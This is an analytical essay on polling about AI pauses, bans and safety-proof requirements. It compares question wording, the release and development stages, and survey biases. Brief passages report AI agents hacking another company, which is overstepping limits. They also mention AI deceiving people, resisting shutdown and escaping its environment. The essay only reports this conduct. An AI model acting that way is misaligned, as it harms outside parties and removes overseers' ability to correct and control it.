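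A pause that ends only when a condition is met might never end. Someone who would accept a six-month delay would not necessarily accept one of 20 years, and neither "until stronger regulations are in place" nor "until proven safe" rules out a delay that long. The Future of Life Institute's proposed prohibition has two conditions, scientific consensus and public support, and it could stay in place if either is unmet. For example, the public might still oppose superintelligence after scientists agreed that developers could build it safely.

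The headline results barely reflect these concerns. The Future of Life Institute found 64% support for an immediate pause until AI is proven safe, close to Verasight's 67%. The pattern is somewhat different among people who took a side. About 84% of them supported YouGov's six-month pause, 80% supported Verasight's pause until stronger regulations, 79% chose the AI Policy Institute's ban over no regulation, and 73% supported the package in the Data for Progress poll.

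That order is consistent with people becoming more reluctant as the possible length of the restriction grows, but it isn't strong evidence, because the population surveyed also changed from all adults to likely voters, and the year from 2023 to 2026. In the Data for Progress poll, 7% took neither side, compared with 17% in Verasight's, so some of the extra opposition may have come from people who would have answered "not sure" in another poll.

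Pollsters may also have reassured respondents by implying that the pause would end. Verasight described its pause as "temporary", and the AI Policy Institute's ban would apply "for the time being". In its report, the institute calls the ban "explicitly temporary", which is true of its stated purpose, but its length would depend on research that might not succeed. Respondents who read "temporary" or "for the time being" may not have considered what would happen if the condition were impossible to meet.

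Others may have considered that the pause could be long and approved. For someone who mainly fears losing control of AI, the six-month pause is the riskier proposal, because it ends even if nothing has improved. That person might welcome a condition that is hard to meet and worry more about a weak law that ends the pause too early. People who expect a short pause and people who hope for a long one could therefore both say yes to the same question. Pollsters could estimate the size of each group by asking supporters how long they expect the pause to last.

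A pollster could measure the effect of the ending by describing the same pause on the same AI to four random groups and changing only when the pause ends: after six months, when Congress passes safety rules, when independent scientists agree that the AI is safe, or never. All four versions would have to omit the word "temporary". YouGov questioned 20,810 people in a single day in April 2023. A sample of that size, split four ways, would be large enough to detect differences of about 2 points, or slightly more after weighting.

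## Proof before release and proof before development

A requirement to prove that AI is safe can apply before a company releases a system or before it builds one. Headline writers often merge these two rules, although they would stop very different amounts of work. Under a release rule, a company could not offer a system to the public without proof, but it could keep building more capable systems. Under a development rule, it would need proof before it started training, so only this rule comes close to a pause.

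### One company under both rules

A company might want to train a superhuman system to write its software, run its research and help design its next model, with no plans to sell access to it.

Under a release rule, this company would have to prove that a system is safe only if it decided to offer that system to the public. It could train a system, test it and use it internally without proof. It could also use that system to help build a more capable successor, which would need no proof either as long as it stayed inside the company.

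A release rule might still slow the company down, because training is expensive and investors may not want to pay for a system that the company can't sell. But the company could earn money from a superhuman system without releasing it, for example by using it to design drugs or trade shares, so losing sales might not be much of a deterrent.

Under a development rule, the company could not start training a system until it had shown that the system would be safe, so it would have no system to test. It could offer test results from smaller models, an analysis of the design or a mathematical argument, but someone would have to judge whether that evidence holds for a much more capable system. Under a release rule, the company could build the system and test it directly. Proof would therefore be harder to get under a development rule, which makes a long halt more likely.

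Someone would also have to decide before training whether the rule covered the planned system. Developers can't know exactly how capable a model will be until they have trained it, so a development rule probably needs a measurable substitute for capability. The pause in Sanders and Casar's bill would use the amount of computation used in training.

A release rule mainly protects people from what customers might do with a system, or from what it might do to customers. It protects them much less if the system causes harm from inside the company. AI less capable than the imagined system has already caused harm this way. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that "no models planned for upcoming release" were involved. A rule that applied only at release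 would not have required OpenAI to prove those models were safe before the attack.

Voluntary pledges to stop work, such as OpenAI's, are a kind of development rule. Fortune reports that OpenAI's safety policy calls for a pause at its "critical" tier until the company can build better controls. Several outside experts thought the Hugging Face attack might have crossed that threshold, though OpenAI had not confirmed it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Future of Life Institute reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause near specified danger thresholds.

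The line between internal use and release isn't always clear. According to the AI Policy Institute, in April 2026 Anthropic limited outside access to Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit weaknesses in widely used software, to a vetted group of partners working on defence. A rule about release "to the public" might not cover that arrangement, but a rule about "deployment" probably would. "Deployment" could even cover the imagined company's use of its own system, though many poll respondents may take the word to mean a product launch.

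### Three polls with high support

Bullfinch Group, a polling firm, surveyed 2,000 adults online for Demand Progress from 6 to 11 September 2025. Its question about proof was clearly about release. Among the 1,700 registered voters, 79% said yes, 10% said no and 10% were unsure. Among all adults, 76% said yes. Demand Progress published the 79% figure on 6 October in *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025), as part of a campaign against a proposal from Senator Ted Cruz that it said would let AI companies bypass federal safety rules.

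The same voters also chose between faster AI progress with less government oversight and "more government oversight, even if it means slower AI progress". More oversight was preferred by 57% to 24%, with 19% unsure. Since 79% wanted proof of safety, at least 22% of voters, or more than a quarter of those who wanted proof, did not choose more oversight. Some of them may have disliked the slowdown, but others may have disliked government oversight, which the question about proof did not mention.

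The second poll comes from Verasight, which surveyed 1,690 adults on its own behalf on 18 and 19 June 2026. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked whether respondents supported requiring companies to have their most powerful systems "reviewed by independent, third-party evaluators before deployment", and 89% did, including 53% who supported it strongly. The reported margin of error, which allows for weighting, is 2.8 points. Verasight's article about the results says that 89% wanted independent reviews but leaves out "before deployment", so a reader could easily take the figure as support for reviews before development.

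A review is also a weaker requirement than proof because, unless the rule says otherwise, a company could still release a system after a bad review. Verasight asked separately about letting the federal government block a release if a system "is found to pose a risk". Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports 80% support, while the full results show 81%, a difference that probably comes from rounding. At least 8% of adults therefore supported the review but not the power to block a release.

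Even with that power, the rule would differ from Demand Progress' proposal when the evidence is inconclusive. If evaluators tested a system for a month and couldn't tell whether it was dangerous, the company could release it under the rule Verasight described, because the government had not found a risk, but not under the rule Demand Progress described, because the company had not proved the system safe. For superhuman AI, where inconclusive tests seem quite likely, this difference could matter more than the gap between 80% and 79%.

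In the third poll, Quinnipiac University surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September 2026, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% supported requiring companies that develop AI to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. The question as reported does not mention a stage, although people often group this result with support for testing before release. The standards could apply to a finished product, to the way a company trains its models, or to both.

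Quinnipiac also gave respondents four options for the pace of AI development in the United States. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. At least 56% of adults therefore supported the safety standards without choosing to stop. Some of them might have accepted a halt if slowing down had not been an option, so support for a halt could be higher than 30%. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, combines the 30% and the 47% into "nearly eight in 10" who favoured "slowing or stopping" AI development, though most of them chose to slow down.

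### Whether the release stage explains the high figures

In these polls, the highest support for proof-first proposals comes from questions about release, which may explain why the proposals are popular. People might readily agree that a company should check a product before selling it, but hesitate to stop the company from building it.

Two polls from autumn 2025 fit that explanation. Demand Progress found that 76% of adults wanted proof before release, and within a month the Future of Life Institute found that 64% thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, as Hardin reports. Each poll surveyed about 2,000 adults, so chance alone would rarely produce a 12-point gap. But the questions also differed in the kind of AI, the standard of proof and the answer options.

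Questions about release do not always draw the highest support. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 82% of voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, but only 71% of the same voters supported a bill to require safety tests before public release (*AI Crosstabs*, 2026).

| Poll | What companies must do | When | In favour | Took neither side | In favour among those who took a side |
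|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand Progress, September 2025, registered voters | prove their systems are safe | before public release | 79% | 10% | 89% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | have their most powerful systems independently reviewed | before deployment | 89% | no such option | 89% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | conduct safety tests on the most powerful systems | before public release | 71% | 16% | 85% |
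| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | demonstrate control of AI smarter than humans | before building | 82% | 10% | 91% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | meet independent safety standards | not stated | 86% | 5% | 91% |

Verasight's 89% is the highest raw figure, but its respondents could not answer "not sure". In the last column, which counts only people who took a side, support varies much less, from 85% to 91%, and the question about building is tied with Quinnipiac's for the highest. These percentages are approximate because people who are unsure might divide differently if they had to choose. Still, they give little reason to think that a question has to be about release to get very high support.

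However, the AI Policy Institute's results don't show that people prefer a development rule, because the two questions had different formats. Voters agreed or disagreed with the statement about building, but they read arguments for and against the bill on testing before judging it. The format seems to affect answers a great deal, especially among young voters. Among those aged 18 to 34, 76% agreed with the statement about building and only 46% supported the bill. Among those aged 35 to 49, the figures were 75% and 72%.

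Young people probably don't care much more than everyone else about the stage at which a rule applies. Their answers varied with the format of the question across the whole poll. On the three agree-or-disagree statements, between 74% and 77% of them agreed. On the eight questions that gave arguments for and against a single policy, their support ranged from 41% to 53%, whether the subject was safety testing, export controls or protection for whistleblowers. Distrust of government doesn't explain the pattern well either, since 77% of them agreed that Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI.

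Comparing each question with others in the same format, however, gives weak evidence that the release rule is more popular than the building rule. The bill on testing before release had the most support of the eight policies presented with arguments, at 71%, while the least popular had 55%. The statement about building had the least agreement of the three statements, at 82% compared with 84% and 86%. The evidence is weak because the differences are small and the questions in each group cover different subjects.

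Support also varies widely among questions about release. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 65% preferred a mandatory government review before release to a voluntary one. When Gallup asked about systems that companies had not yet released, 72% wanted independent experts to carry out safety tests. Together with Verasight's 89%, these results span 24 points, twice the gap between the two polls from autumn 2025.

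A split-ballot experiment could isolate the effect of the stage by changing only "build" to "release" in a question about superhuman AI. None of these polls did that, so although they show that questions about development can also get very high support, they can't measure how much the stage matters.

### Familiar rules for dangerous products

People may support proof before release because they already expect it of other products. Verasight's *March 2026 Variety Survey* (2026) asked 3,846 adults how much the government should regulate eight industries. The share who wanted "significant regulation" was 60% for pharmaceuticals, 56% for AI, 45% for airlines and 17% for restaurants. Most people seem to group AI with products that can do serious harm.

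People can want such rules without wanting less of the product. In the same survey, 89% thought that the benefits of aeroplanes outweigh the harms, and 89% also wanted at least some regulation of airlines. Someone who thinks about AI this way could support a strict safety check but be unlikely to support a pause, because they still hope companies build the technology quickly.

The AI Policy Institute's poll provides a rough test of whether reminding people of other products raises support. One question included the argument that AI needs checks "just like other products that could affect public safety", and 65% supported a formal review. Another mentioned the review of new drugs, and 68% preferred a formal review to light-touch oversight. The bill on safety tests had more support, 71%, without any such comparison. An explicit reminder therefore doesn't seem to add much, but respondents may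 have made the comparison without being reminded.

These data can't show whether the release stage itself appeals to people or whether familiar product rules do, because a question about release naturally brings those rules to mind. Familiar rules don't always begin at release, either. An American company, for example, needs a federal permit before it starts to build a nuclear power station. Some of the 82% who would not let companies build uncontrolled superhuman AI may have been thinking of rules like that.

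### Costs the question leaves out

Another possibility is that proof-first proposals are popular because they seem to have no downside. Demand Progress' question about proof, Verasight's questions and the AI Policy Institute's statement about building didn't mention any. A person could say yes to all of them without considering what society might lose if AI arrived later.

Quinnipiac told respondents that standards might slow AI development, and 86% still supported them. The Demand Progress release also cites a Gallup poll in which 80% wanted the government to put AI safety first even if development slowed. Support can therefore be very high even when a question mentions a slowdown, so the absence of a stated drawback can't be the whole explanation.

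How a pollster presents the slowdown may matter more than whether the question mentions it. Quinnipiac included the slowdown in a proposal that people could support or oppose, while Demand Progress asked people to weigh oversight against faster progress and got 57%. The two questions also differed in whether they mentioned the government, and they were asked a year apart, so the 29-point gap doesn't measure the effect of the format alone.

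Slowing development is also much less drastic than stopping it. None of the three high-scoring questions mentioned that companies might be unable to provide the proof, or that a whole line of research could stop for years as a result. The polls show that people can still support safety requirements after a mild warning that development would slow, but not whether they would if warned that it might stop.

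### The AI people have in mind

Respondents may also picture the AI they already use. Demand Progress asked only about companies' "systems", which could mean a chatbot, a photo editor or something far more powerful. But its previous question mentioned weapons and blackmail, so at least some people were probably thinking of more dangerous uses.

Verasight's question on independent reviews specified companies' "most powerful AI systems", but respondents had first answered questions about ChatGPT, Google Gemini and similar tools, and rated their worries about jobs and privacy and their excitement about uses in medicine and education. The questions on biological weapons and systems that humans can't shut down came later. When they answered the question on reviews, the most powerful system many respondents could picture may have been a chatbot.

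High support for checks doesn't appear to depend on people imagining everyday software, since support is about as high when the question describes superhuman AI. The AI Policy Institute found 82% support for checks on AI smarter than humans. In Voice of the People's *Artificial Intelligence*, 81% favoured tests for programs that make decisions in areas such as banking and healthcare, although those respondents had read a briefing first.

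It is still unclear which AI systems the 79% and the 89% of respondents had in mind. Someone who wants a company to test its next chatbot would give Demand Progress the same answer as someone who wants proof that a superhuman system will stay under control, and both would count as supporters of proof before release. A follow-up question about which systems they meant would show how many belong to each group.

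## Surveys that put both framings to the same people

At least three polls have each put a proof-first question and a question about stopping AI work to the same sample, so differences between the answers can't come from the date or the choice of respondents. They are the Future of Life Institute's poll from autumn 2025, a British poll from January 2025 for the campaign group ControlAI, and the AI Policy Institute's poll from June 2026. Equal support for two proposals in one poll still doesn't show that the same people support both. If each has 64% support, the two groups of supporters could be identical or could share fewer than half their members.

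### What respondents read first

Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online for the Future of Life Institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025, reaching them by text message and through panels. Its report begins with what people know about AI, then covers benefits and risks, when people expect advanced AI, who should control it and which policies they support. The question of whether anyone should build advanced AI comes near the end. The questionnaire may not have followed exactly this order, but respondents read a description of each kind of AI before judging its benefits and risks.

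The description of expert-level AI listed seven abilities, such as diagnosing patients as well as specialist doctors and carrying out a company's business plans without supervision. The abilities listed for superhuman AI included making discoveries far beyond human researchers, outmanoeuvring human organisations and designing better AI. According to the description, many AI researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Both descriptions ended by presenting the technology as controversial. For expert-level AI, proponents expected "many benefits" and critics "significant risks", while for superhuman AI the wording was "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks".

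Respondents then rated a list of benefits as reasons to develop each kind of AI, and a list of risks as reasons not to. The most persuasive benefit of expert-level AI was curing diseases, which 83% called a good reason to develop it. The most persuasive risk was that systems would pursue their goals in harmful ways, which 64% called a good reason not to. On average, 68% thought each benefit of expert-level AI was a good reason to develop it, and 62% thought each risk was a good reason not to. For superhuman AI, the risks were more persuasive than the benefits, with averages of about 65% for the risks and 60% for the benefits.

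### Two results of 64%

Respondents picked one of several answers to the question about whether to build superhuman AI. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% said never and 34% said only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe, which together make up the first figure of 64%. (Transformer is an AI news site whose publisher receives donations from the Future of Life Institute.) Respondents also answered the same question about expert-level AI.

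| Answer | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only once confirmed safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Between the cautious and permissive answers ("ambiguous") | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

The remaining 4% or so in each column were presumably unsure.

Only the 34% gave a proof-first answer about superhuman AI. The 30% who said never rejected it even if somebody could prove it safe. In the institute's press release, Hardin combines the two groups and mentions only the wait for scientific agreement. The Future of Life Institute's own summary includes the second group by adding "or should never be developed". A law that let companies go ahead once they had proof would give the 34% what they asked for. The 30% might prefer it to no law, but it would permit something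 they said should never happen.

The share who would accept proof was 40% for expert-level AI and 34% for superhuman AI. The share who said never was 13 points higher for superhuman AI, at 30% compared with 17%. Combined, the two cautious answers were only 7 points higher. People seem less willing to treat proof as sufficient when the AI is more powerful.

The other 64% comes from a different part of the survey, where respondents rated several approaches to developing advanced AI one at a time, from strong support to strong opposition. It is the share who supported an "immediate pause until safety is proven", a hybrid of the two framings. Respondents did not have to choose between the pause and the other approaches.

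A person could easily be in one of these groups and not the other. Someone who wants proof before companies build superhuman AI might oppose the pause because it would also stop work on expert-level AI, or because superhuman AI seems too distant to justify stopping now. Someone who never wants superhuman AI might dislike a temporary pause. A person with no settled view on superhuman AI might still want a pause while experts study the risks.

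### How many people gave both answers

If *a*% of a sample gives one answer and *b*% gives another, the percentage giving both is at least *a* + *b* − 100 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *a* and *b*.

Suppose that, in a sample of 2,000, 1,280 people (64%) gave one of the two cautious answers on superhuman AI and 1,280 supported the pause. Even if all 720 people who did not give a cautious answer supported the pause, the other 560 supporters must have given one. Between 560 and 1,280 people, or 28% to 64% of the sample, therefore did both.

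For the proof-first answer alone, the minimum overlap with support for the pause is zero. The 34% who would build superhuman AI only once it was confirmed safe amount to 680 people, and all of them could be among the 720 who did not support the pause, although that is very unlikely.

If answers to the two questions were unrelated, 41% of adults (0.64 × 0.64) would be in both of the 64% groups. People who worry about AI should be more likely to give each answer, so the real overlap is probably higher. If it were 50%, 14% of adults would support the pause without giving a cautious answer on superhuman AI, and another 14% would give a cautious answer without supporting the pause.

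A cross-tabulation, which splits the answers to one question by the answers to another, would replace these guesses with a number. The Future of Life Institute has published breakdowns by characteristics such as party, sex, age, income, education, knowledge of AI and use of AI tools, but none that splits support for the pause by people's answers on superhuman AI. Bryson Gillette could produce that table from the answers it already has.

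The firm did publish one such comparison, between answers about superhuman AI and answers about expert-level AI. Of the 64% who gave a cautious answer on superhuman AI, 18% (about 12% of all adults) were "ambiguous" or permissive about expert-level AI. If this group understood "advanced AI" to include expert-level AI, an immediate pause would go further than they wanted.

But support for the pause was higher than the combined 57% who said companies should never develop expert-level AI, or should do so only once it is confirmed safe. So at least 7% of adults must have supported an immediate pause on advanced AI without giving either of those answers. Some may have assumed the pause applied only to superhuman AI. Others may have supported a pause when asked about it alone, but chosen a less cautious answer when the question offered several ways to proceed.

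The demographic breakdowns give mixed evidence on whether the people who gave a cautious answer on superhuman AI also tended to support a pause. Women were over-represented among those who gave a cautious answer, and the pause was women's third most popular approach but was not in men's top three. That is consistent with the same people tending to give both answers, but the results by knowledge of AI suggest otherwise. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what current AI can do and divided them into three groups by score. In the lowest-scoring group, 49% gave a cautious answer on superhuman AI, compared with 72% in the highest-scoring group. But the pause was the second most popular approach in the lowest-scoring group and was not in the highest-scoring group's top three. These rankings don't show how many people supported the pause, so support could still have been higher in the highest-scoring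 group.

### When most approaches are popular

The survey found more support for some forms of regulation than for the pause. The Future of Life Institute reports that 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 12% opposed strong regulation. Support was about as high for regulating AI like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before deployment. "Regulation like software" must have had between 64% and about 73% support, because it came third in the full rankings, ahead of the pause.

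The 9-point gap in support between heavy regulation and the pause is too large to be due to chance. Even if the two groups of supporters overlapped as little as possible, sampling error would usually move the gap by no more than 3.5 points, before accounting for weighting. Heavy regulation allows development to continue, so the gap could mean that some people want controls but not a halt. The two approaches also differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't isolate that preference.

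Many respondents must have supported several approaches. At least 37% backed both slow development and an immediate pause. At least about 37% backed both regulating AI like pharmaceuticals and regulating it like software, although the two are usually regulated very differently. In the United States, new medicines need government approval before they can be sold, while most software does not.

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a survey proposes, could explain part of this, since respondents were asked whether they supported or opposed each approach. But a person can also sincerely support all of them. Someone who thinks AI companies face too few rules may see each approach as an improvement on the present. Someone else may want a pause now, followed by slow, regulated development.

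Support for unrestricted development is harder to explain in this way. Among people who scored low on the knowledge test, 39% supported it, although heavily regulated development was the most popular approach in that group. When the same people had to choose one answer about how companies should develop each kind of AI, only 21% chose a permissive answer for expert-level AI and 23% for superhuman AI. At least 16% of the group therefore supported unrestricted development in the ratings but did not choose a permissive answer for superhuman AI.

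That is a sign of acquiescence, and it appears among people who know relatively little about AI, where one would expect it to be strongest. But the group had only about 300 people, and some may have been thinking of different technologies when they answered the two questions. People who work in AI or machine learning also gave contradictory answers. Of these, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavily regulated development, so at least a few must have supported both.

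Some respondents tend to agree with any statement, and researchers can reduce this bias by asking about a proposal in both directions. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) asked people to rate two statements on a seven-point scale, "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and the same statement with "I oppose". The researchers reversed the scores on the second, so someone who answered 6 to both would score 6 and 2, an average of 4, the middle of the scale. The full measure also included a statement supporting public campaigns to slow AI, and answering 6 to that too would raise the average to about 4.7. The measure of support for banning advanced AI had no reversed statement, so a person who answered 6 throughout would score 6 on it and appear to favor a ban more strongly than a slowdown.

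The institute's pause item had no matching statement against a pause, so the 64% support it found may partly reflect people's tendency to agree with statements. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, reversing the question on slowing AI suggested that support was about 8 points lower than it first appeared. If the same tendency added as much to the pause result, support would be nearer 56%, still a majority. The 64% who gave a cautious answer on superhuman AI is probably the more reliable figure, because those respondents had to choose between different answers and could not simply agree.

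### The sponsor and its introductory text

The Future of Life Institute released the poll to support its 2025 statement, so it had an interest in the results. Its president, Max Tegmark, emphasized the finding that 5% wanted companies to develop superhuman AI "as quickly as possible". Hardin quotes him as saying, "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But that 95% includes about 11% who wanted development through normal business processes, 16% whom Bryson Gillette called ambiguous, and people who were unsure. The 64% is a much better estimate of how many wanted to hold superhuman AI back.

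The Future of Life Institute also said the poll showed that adults preferred oversight like that of pharmaceuticals to industry "self-regulation". As far as the ratings show, support for drug-style regulation was at most about 9 points higher than support for software-style regulation, and many people supported both. Software-style regulation was the most popular approach among men, daily users of AI and households earning at least $100,000.

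The introductory text gives critics a reason to doubt the size of the majorities. Respondents read about extreme risks and a possible leap to superhuman AI within weeks, and they considered human extinction as a reason not to build it. The Future of Life Institute's knowledge test also included AI's ability to deceive people and resist being shut down, which may have put those dangers in respondents' minds early on. Many Americans would not have thought about any of this if a pollster had phoned to ask about a pause.

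Respondents also considered 13 benefits alongside the 12 risks, and the most persuasive item on either list was curing diseases. About two-thirds accepted scientific breakthroughs and an end to scarcity as good reasons to build superhuman AI, and roughly the same share accepted the risk of extinction as a good reason not to. Respondents also didn't simply accept the alarming parts of the text. Bryson Gillette reports that they were less sure that expert-level AI would lead to superhuman AI than that advanced AI could cause serious harm, even though the text said many researchers expected a rapid transition.

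The survey had no group that skipped the text, so it is hard to tell whether the text raised or lowered support for caution. The results describe what adults thought after reading about the subject, which may differ from what they would say otherwise. Comparisons within the survey are more reliable than the levels themselves, because the same respondents saw the same material. For example, the text could have raised both figures of 64%, but it is less likely to explain why more people supported heavy regulation than a pause.

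### The British poll for ControlAI

YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults on 16 and 17 January 2025 for ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI. In the TIME article *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does*, Perrigo (2025) reported that 87% would back a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and that 60% supported outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI.

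The totals alone show that the two proposals did not have all the same supporters. At least 27% of adults, almost a third of those who wanted proof, backed the law on proof but not the prohibition. Between 47% and 60% of the sample backed both. Nearly everyone who supported the prohibition may also have supported the proof requirement.

These answers don't necessarily conflict. The release rule that the 87% were judging covered AI systems in general but would let companies keep building them, while the prohibition would stop development only of smarter-than-human AI. As Perrigo describes it, the prohibition also had no ending condition, so someone who would welcome superhuman AI once it was proven safe had good reason to reject the prohibition.

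The American poll suggests how much that missing condition could matter. When Americans could also choose to wait for confirmation that superhuman AI was safe, only 30% said that nobody should ever develop it. In Britain, 60% supported outlawing smarter-than-human AI when the question was about the prohibition alone. The countries and definitions differ, so the comparison is rough, but many of the 60% may have meant "not yet". Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, took a similar position when he told Perrigo that nobody should pursue superintelligent systems "until we know how to prove that they're safe".

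Support also varied among the prohibitions in the poll: 60% would outlaw smarter-than-human AI, 63% would prohibit AI that can make itself smarter or more powerful, and 75% would prohibit AI that can escape its environment. Since all three are prohibitions, a dislike of prohibition evidently doesn't explain the differences. Smarter-than-human AI might sound useful as well as dangerous, whereas an AI that escapes sounds like a failure of safety.

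ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) also reports that 73% favoured "halting the quick development of superintelligence". At least 13% of adults therefore favoured this without wanting to outlaw smarter-than-human AI. They may have objected to the speed, because halting *quick* development could mean stopping or slowing down. ControlAI also describes the 87% as support for "a safety regime for AI development", which readers could take to mean proof before development, although Perrigo's report makes clear that the law would apply before release.

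Support for the prohibition appears not to have grown since ControlAI's earlier YouGov poll in October 2023. *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (ControlAI, 2023) reports that 60% wanted public policy to prevent superintelligent AI from emerging. The 2025 figure was the same, but the wording had changed, so support could have risen or fallen slightly.

Like the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI has an interest in the results of its own polls. It promotes the policies that YouGov asked about, and it released the 2025 results with a statement from 16 British lawmakers calling for laws on superintelligence. But its choice of questions can't explain why one of its preferred policies got 27 points more support than another.

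### Voters who want control but not a ban

The most recent evidence is the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, in which the same voters judged the "not build" statement and answered both questions about a ban. The table shows the overlap calculation for this poll and the other two.

| Poll | One answer | The other answer | Share giving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | never build superhuman AI, or only once safe (64%) | immediate pause until safety is proven (64%) | 28–64% |
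| Future of Life Institute | slow, heavily regulated development (73%) | immediate pause until safety is proven (64%) | 37–64% |
| ControlAI | prove systems safe before release (87%) | outlaw smarter-than-human AI (60%) | 47–60% |
| AI Policy Institute | not build until control is demonstrated (82%) | ban, when the alternative is no regulation (63%) | 45–63% |
| AI Policy Institute | not build until control is demonstrated (82%) | ban, when the alternative is mandatory safeguards (21%) | 3–21% |
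| AI Policy Institute | not build until control is demonstrated (82%) | mandatory safeguards, when the alternative is a ban (66%) | 48–66% |

At least 48% of voters both wanted companies to demonstrate control before building AI smarter than humans and preferred mandatory safeguards to a ban. They are a clear majority of the 82% who agreed with the proof-first statement. At most 21% of voters, or about a quarter of those who agreed, can have both agreed and preferred the ban.

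One reason may be how the AI Policy Institute described the safeguards. Companies would have to build in protections against the worst dangers, such as people using AI to make biological weapons or AI escaping human control. A voter who assumed the safeguards would work could think they already met the demand for control, and that a ban would stop companies from building something safe. A voter who doubted that anybody could build such safeguards would have more reason to choose the ban. The institute didn't ask voters whether they thought the safeguards would work.

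The ban wasn't limited to AI smarter than humans, so a voter could also reject it and still want a halt once AI reached that point. The 21% is therefore a poor estimate of support for stopping superhuman AI, but it is a good reason not to count all 82% as supporters of a general ban.

Support for the ban has also changed more than support for having no regulation. An AI Policy Institute poll of 1,228 people in January 2025 offered a similar choice between banning the development of more powerful AI and no regulation. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports that 48% preferred the ban and 18% no regulation. By June 2026, 63% preferred the ban and 17% no regulation. The share who chose neither fell from 34% to about 20%, nearly as much as support for the ban rose. The later question described both options more fully, which may have helped some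 undecided people choose.

The party gap was also new. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the share who preferred the ban rose from 47% to 73% among Democrats and from 48% to 56% among Republicans. If Republicans had simply disliked bans, there should have been a gap in 2025 too. Yet in June 2026 the two parties still agreed almost equally with the proof-first statement, so a politician who used it to predict support for a ban would have missed the gap.

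## How endorsements, arguments and China change the answers

Everyone in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll read the same introductory text, so the results can't show whether the text changed anyone's mind. Testing that requires varying what people read, as YouGov did in April 2023 when it asked about the proposed six-month pause. Other pollsters have since tested the effects of news coverage, opposing arguments and the prospect of China taking the lead in AI, mostly with weaker methods.

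### The technology leaders' letter

YouGov (2023) first asked about the pause on 3 April. The question quoted the fears of the technology leaders who had signed the open letter, and it included no objections to the pause. Support was 69%, including 41% who were strongly in favour.

After feedback on the poll, YouGov ran its split-ballot experiment from 7 to 11 April to test whether this one-sided introduction had influenced the result. The version that gave both sides added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research that could bring "enormous social and economic benefits".

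| Poll | What people read before the question | Support | Oppose | Took neither side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April | the letter and its warning | 69% | 13% | 18% |
| 7–11 April | nothing | 57% | 22% | 21% |
| 7–11 April | the letter and its warning | 61% | 19% | 20% |
| 7–11 April | the letter, its warning and the critics' reply | 60% | 20% | 20% |

In the April experiment, mentioning the letter added 4 points to support for a pause. Allowing for chance, but not for weighting, the true effect could range from a fall of 3 or 4 points to a rise of 11 or 12. The letter did not create the majority, because people who read nothing about it still supported a pause by 57% to 22%, and the margin of error for the 57% is a little over 5 points.

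The effect of the critics' reply is just as uncertain. Adding it lowered support by 1 point, but that result is also compatible with a true drop of 8 points. The test was also rather weak because the letter had already been in the news, so some people in the group that read nothing would have known who wanted a pause and why.

The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the endorsement from the effect of the argument. People who read about the letter learned both that technology leaders wanted a pause and that they feared "profound risks to society and humanity". These could have had opposite effects on support that cancelled out, for example if some people found the warning persuasive but distrusted the technology leaders.

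The drop from 69% to 61% was between two groups that read the same words. YouGov did not assign people at random to the earlier or the later poll, so anything that differed between the polls could have caused the drop. The 12-point gap between the original 69% and the 57% for the bare question therefore does not measure the letter's effect, because 8 of those points separate two groups that both read about the letter.

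One difference was in the earlier questions. On 3 April, people had just considered whether AI would become more intelligent than humans. In the follow-up, they had considered how likely humanity was to end and had rated AI alongside eight other possible causes, such as nuclear weapons and an asteroid impact. This comparison could have made a pause on AI seem less urgent, because people were more concerned about nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change than about AI. Thinking about extinction might, however, be expected to raise support for a pause.

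People don't seem to have become less worried about AI between the two polls. In both, 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. A general change of mood is therefore less likely to explain the drop in support, although fading news coverage of the letter could still have mattered.

Both polls were about a pause, with no requirement to prove safety. YouGov published them as its own polling and did not name an outside sponsor.

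### A more neutral question about the pause

On 14 April, three days after the YouGov experiment ended, the think tank Rethink Priorities asked Americans a similar question in a survey it funded and conducted itself (Elsey and Moss 2023, *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*). The question said that "some" technology leaders, rather than more than 1,000, had signed the letter, and briefly gave the view of other technology leaders who disagreed. Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% of adults supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know.

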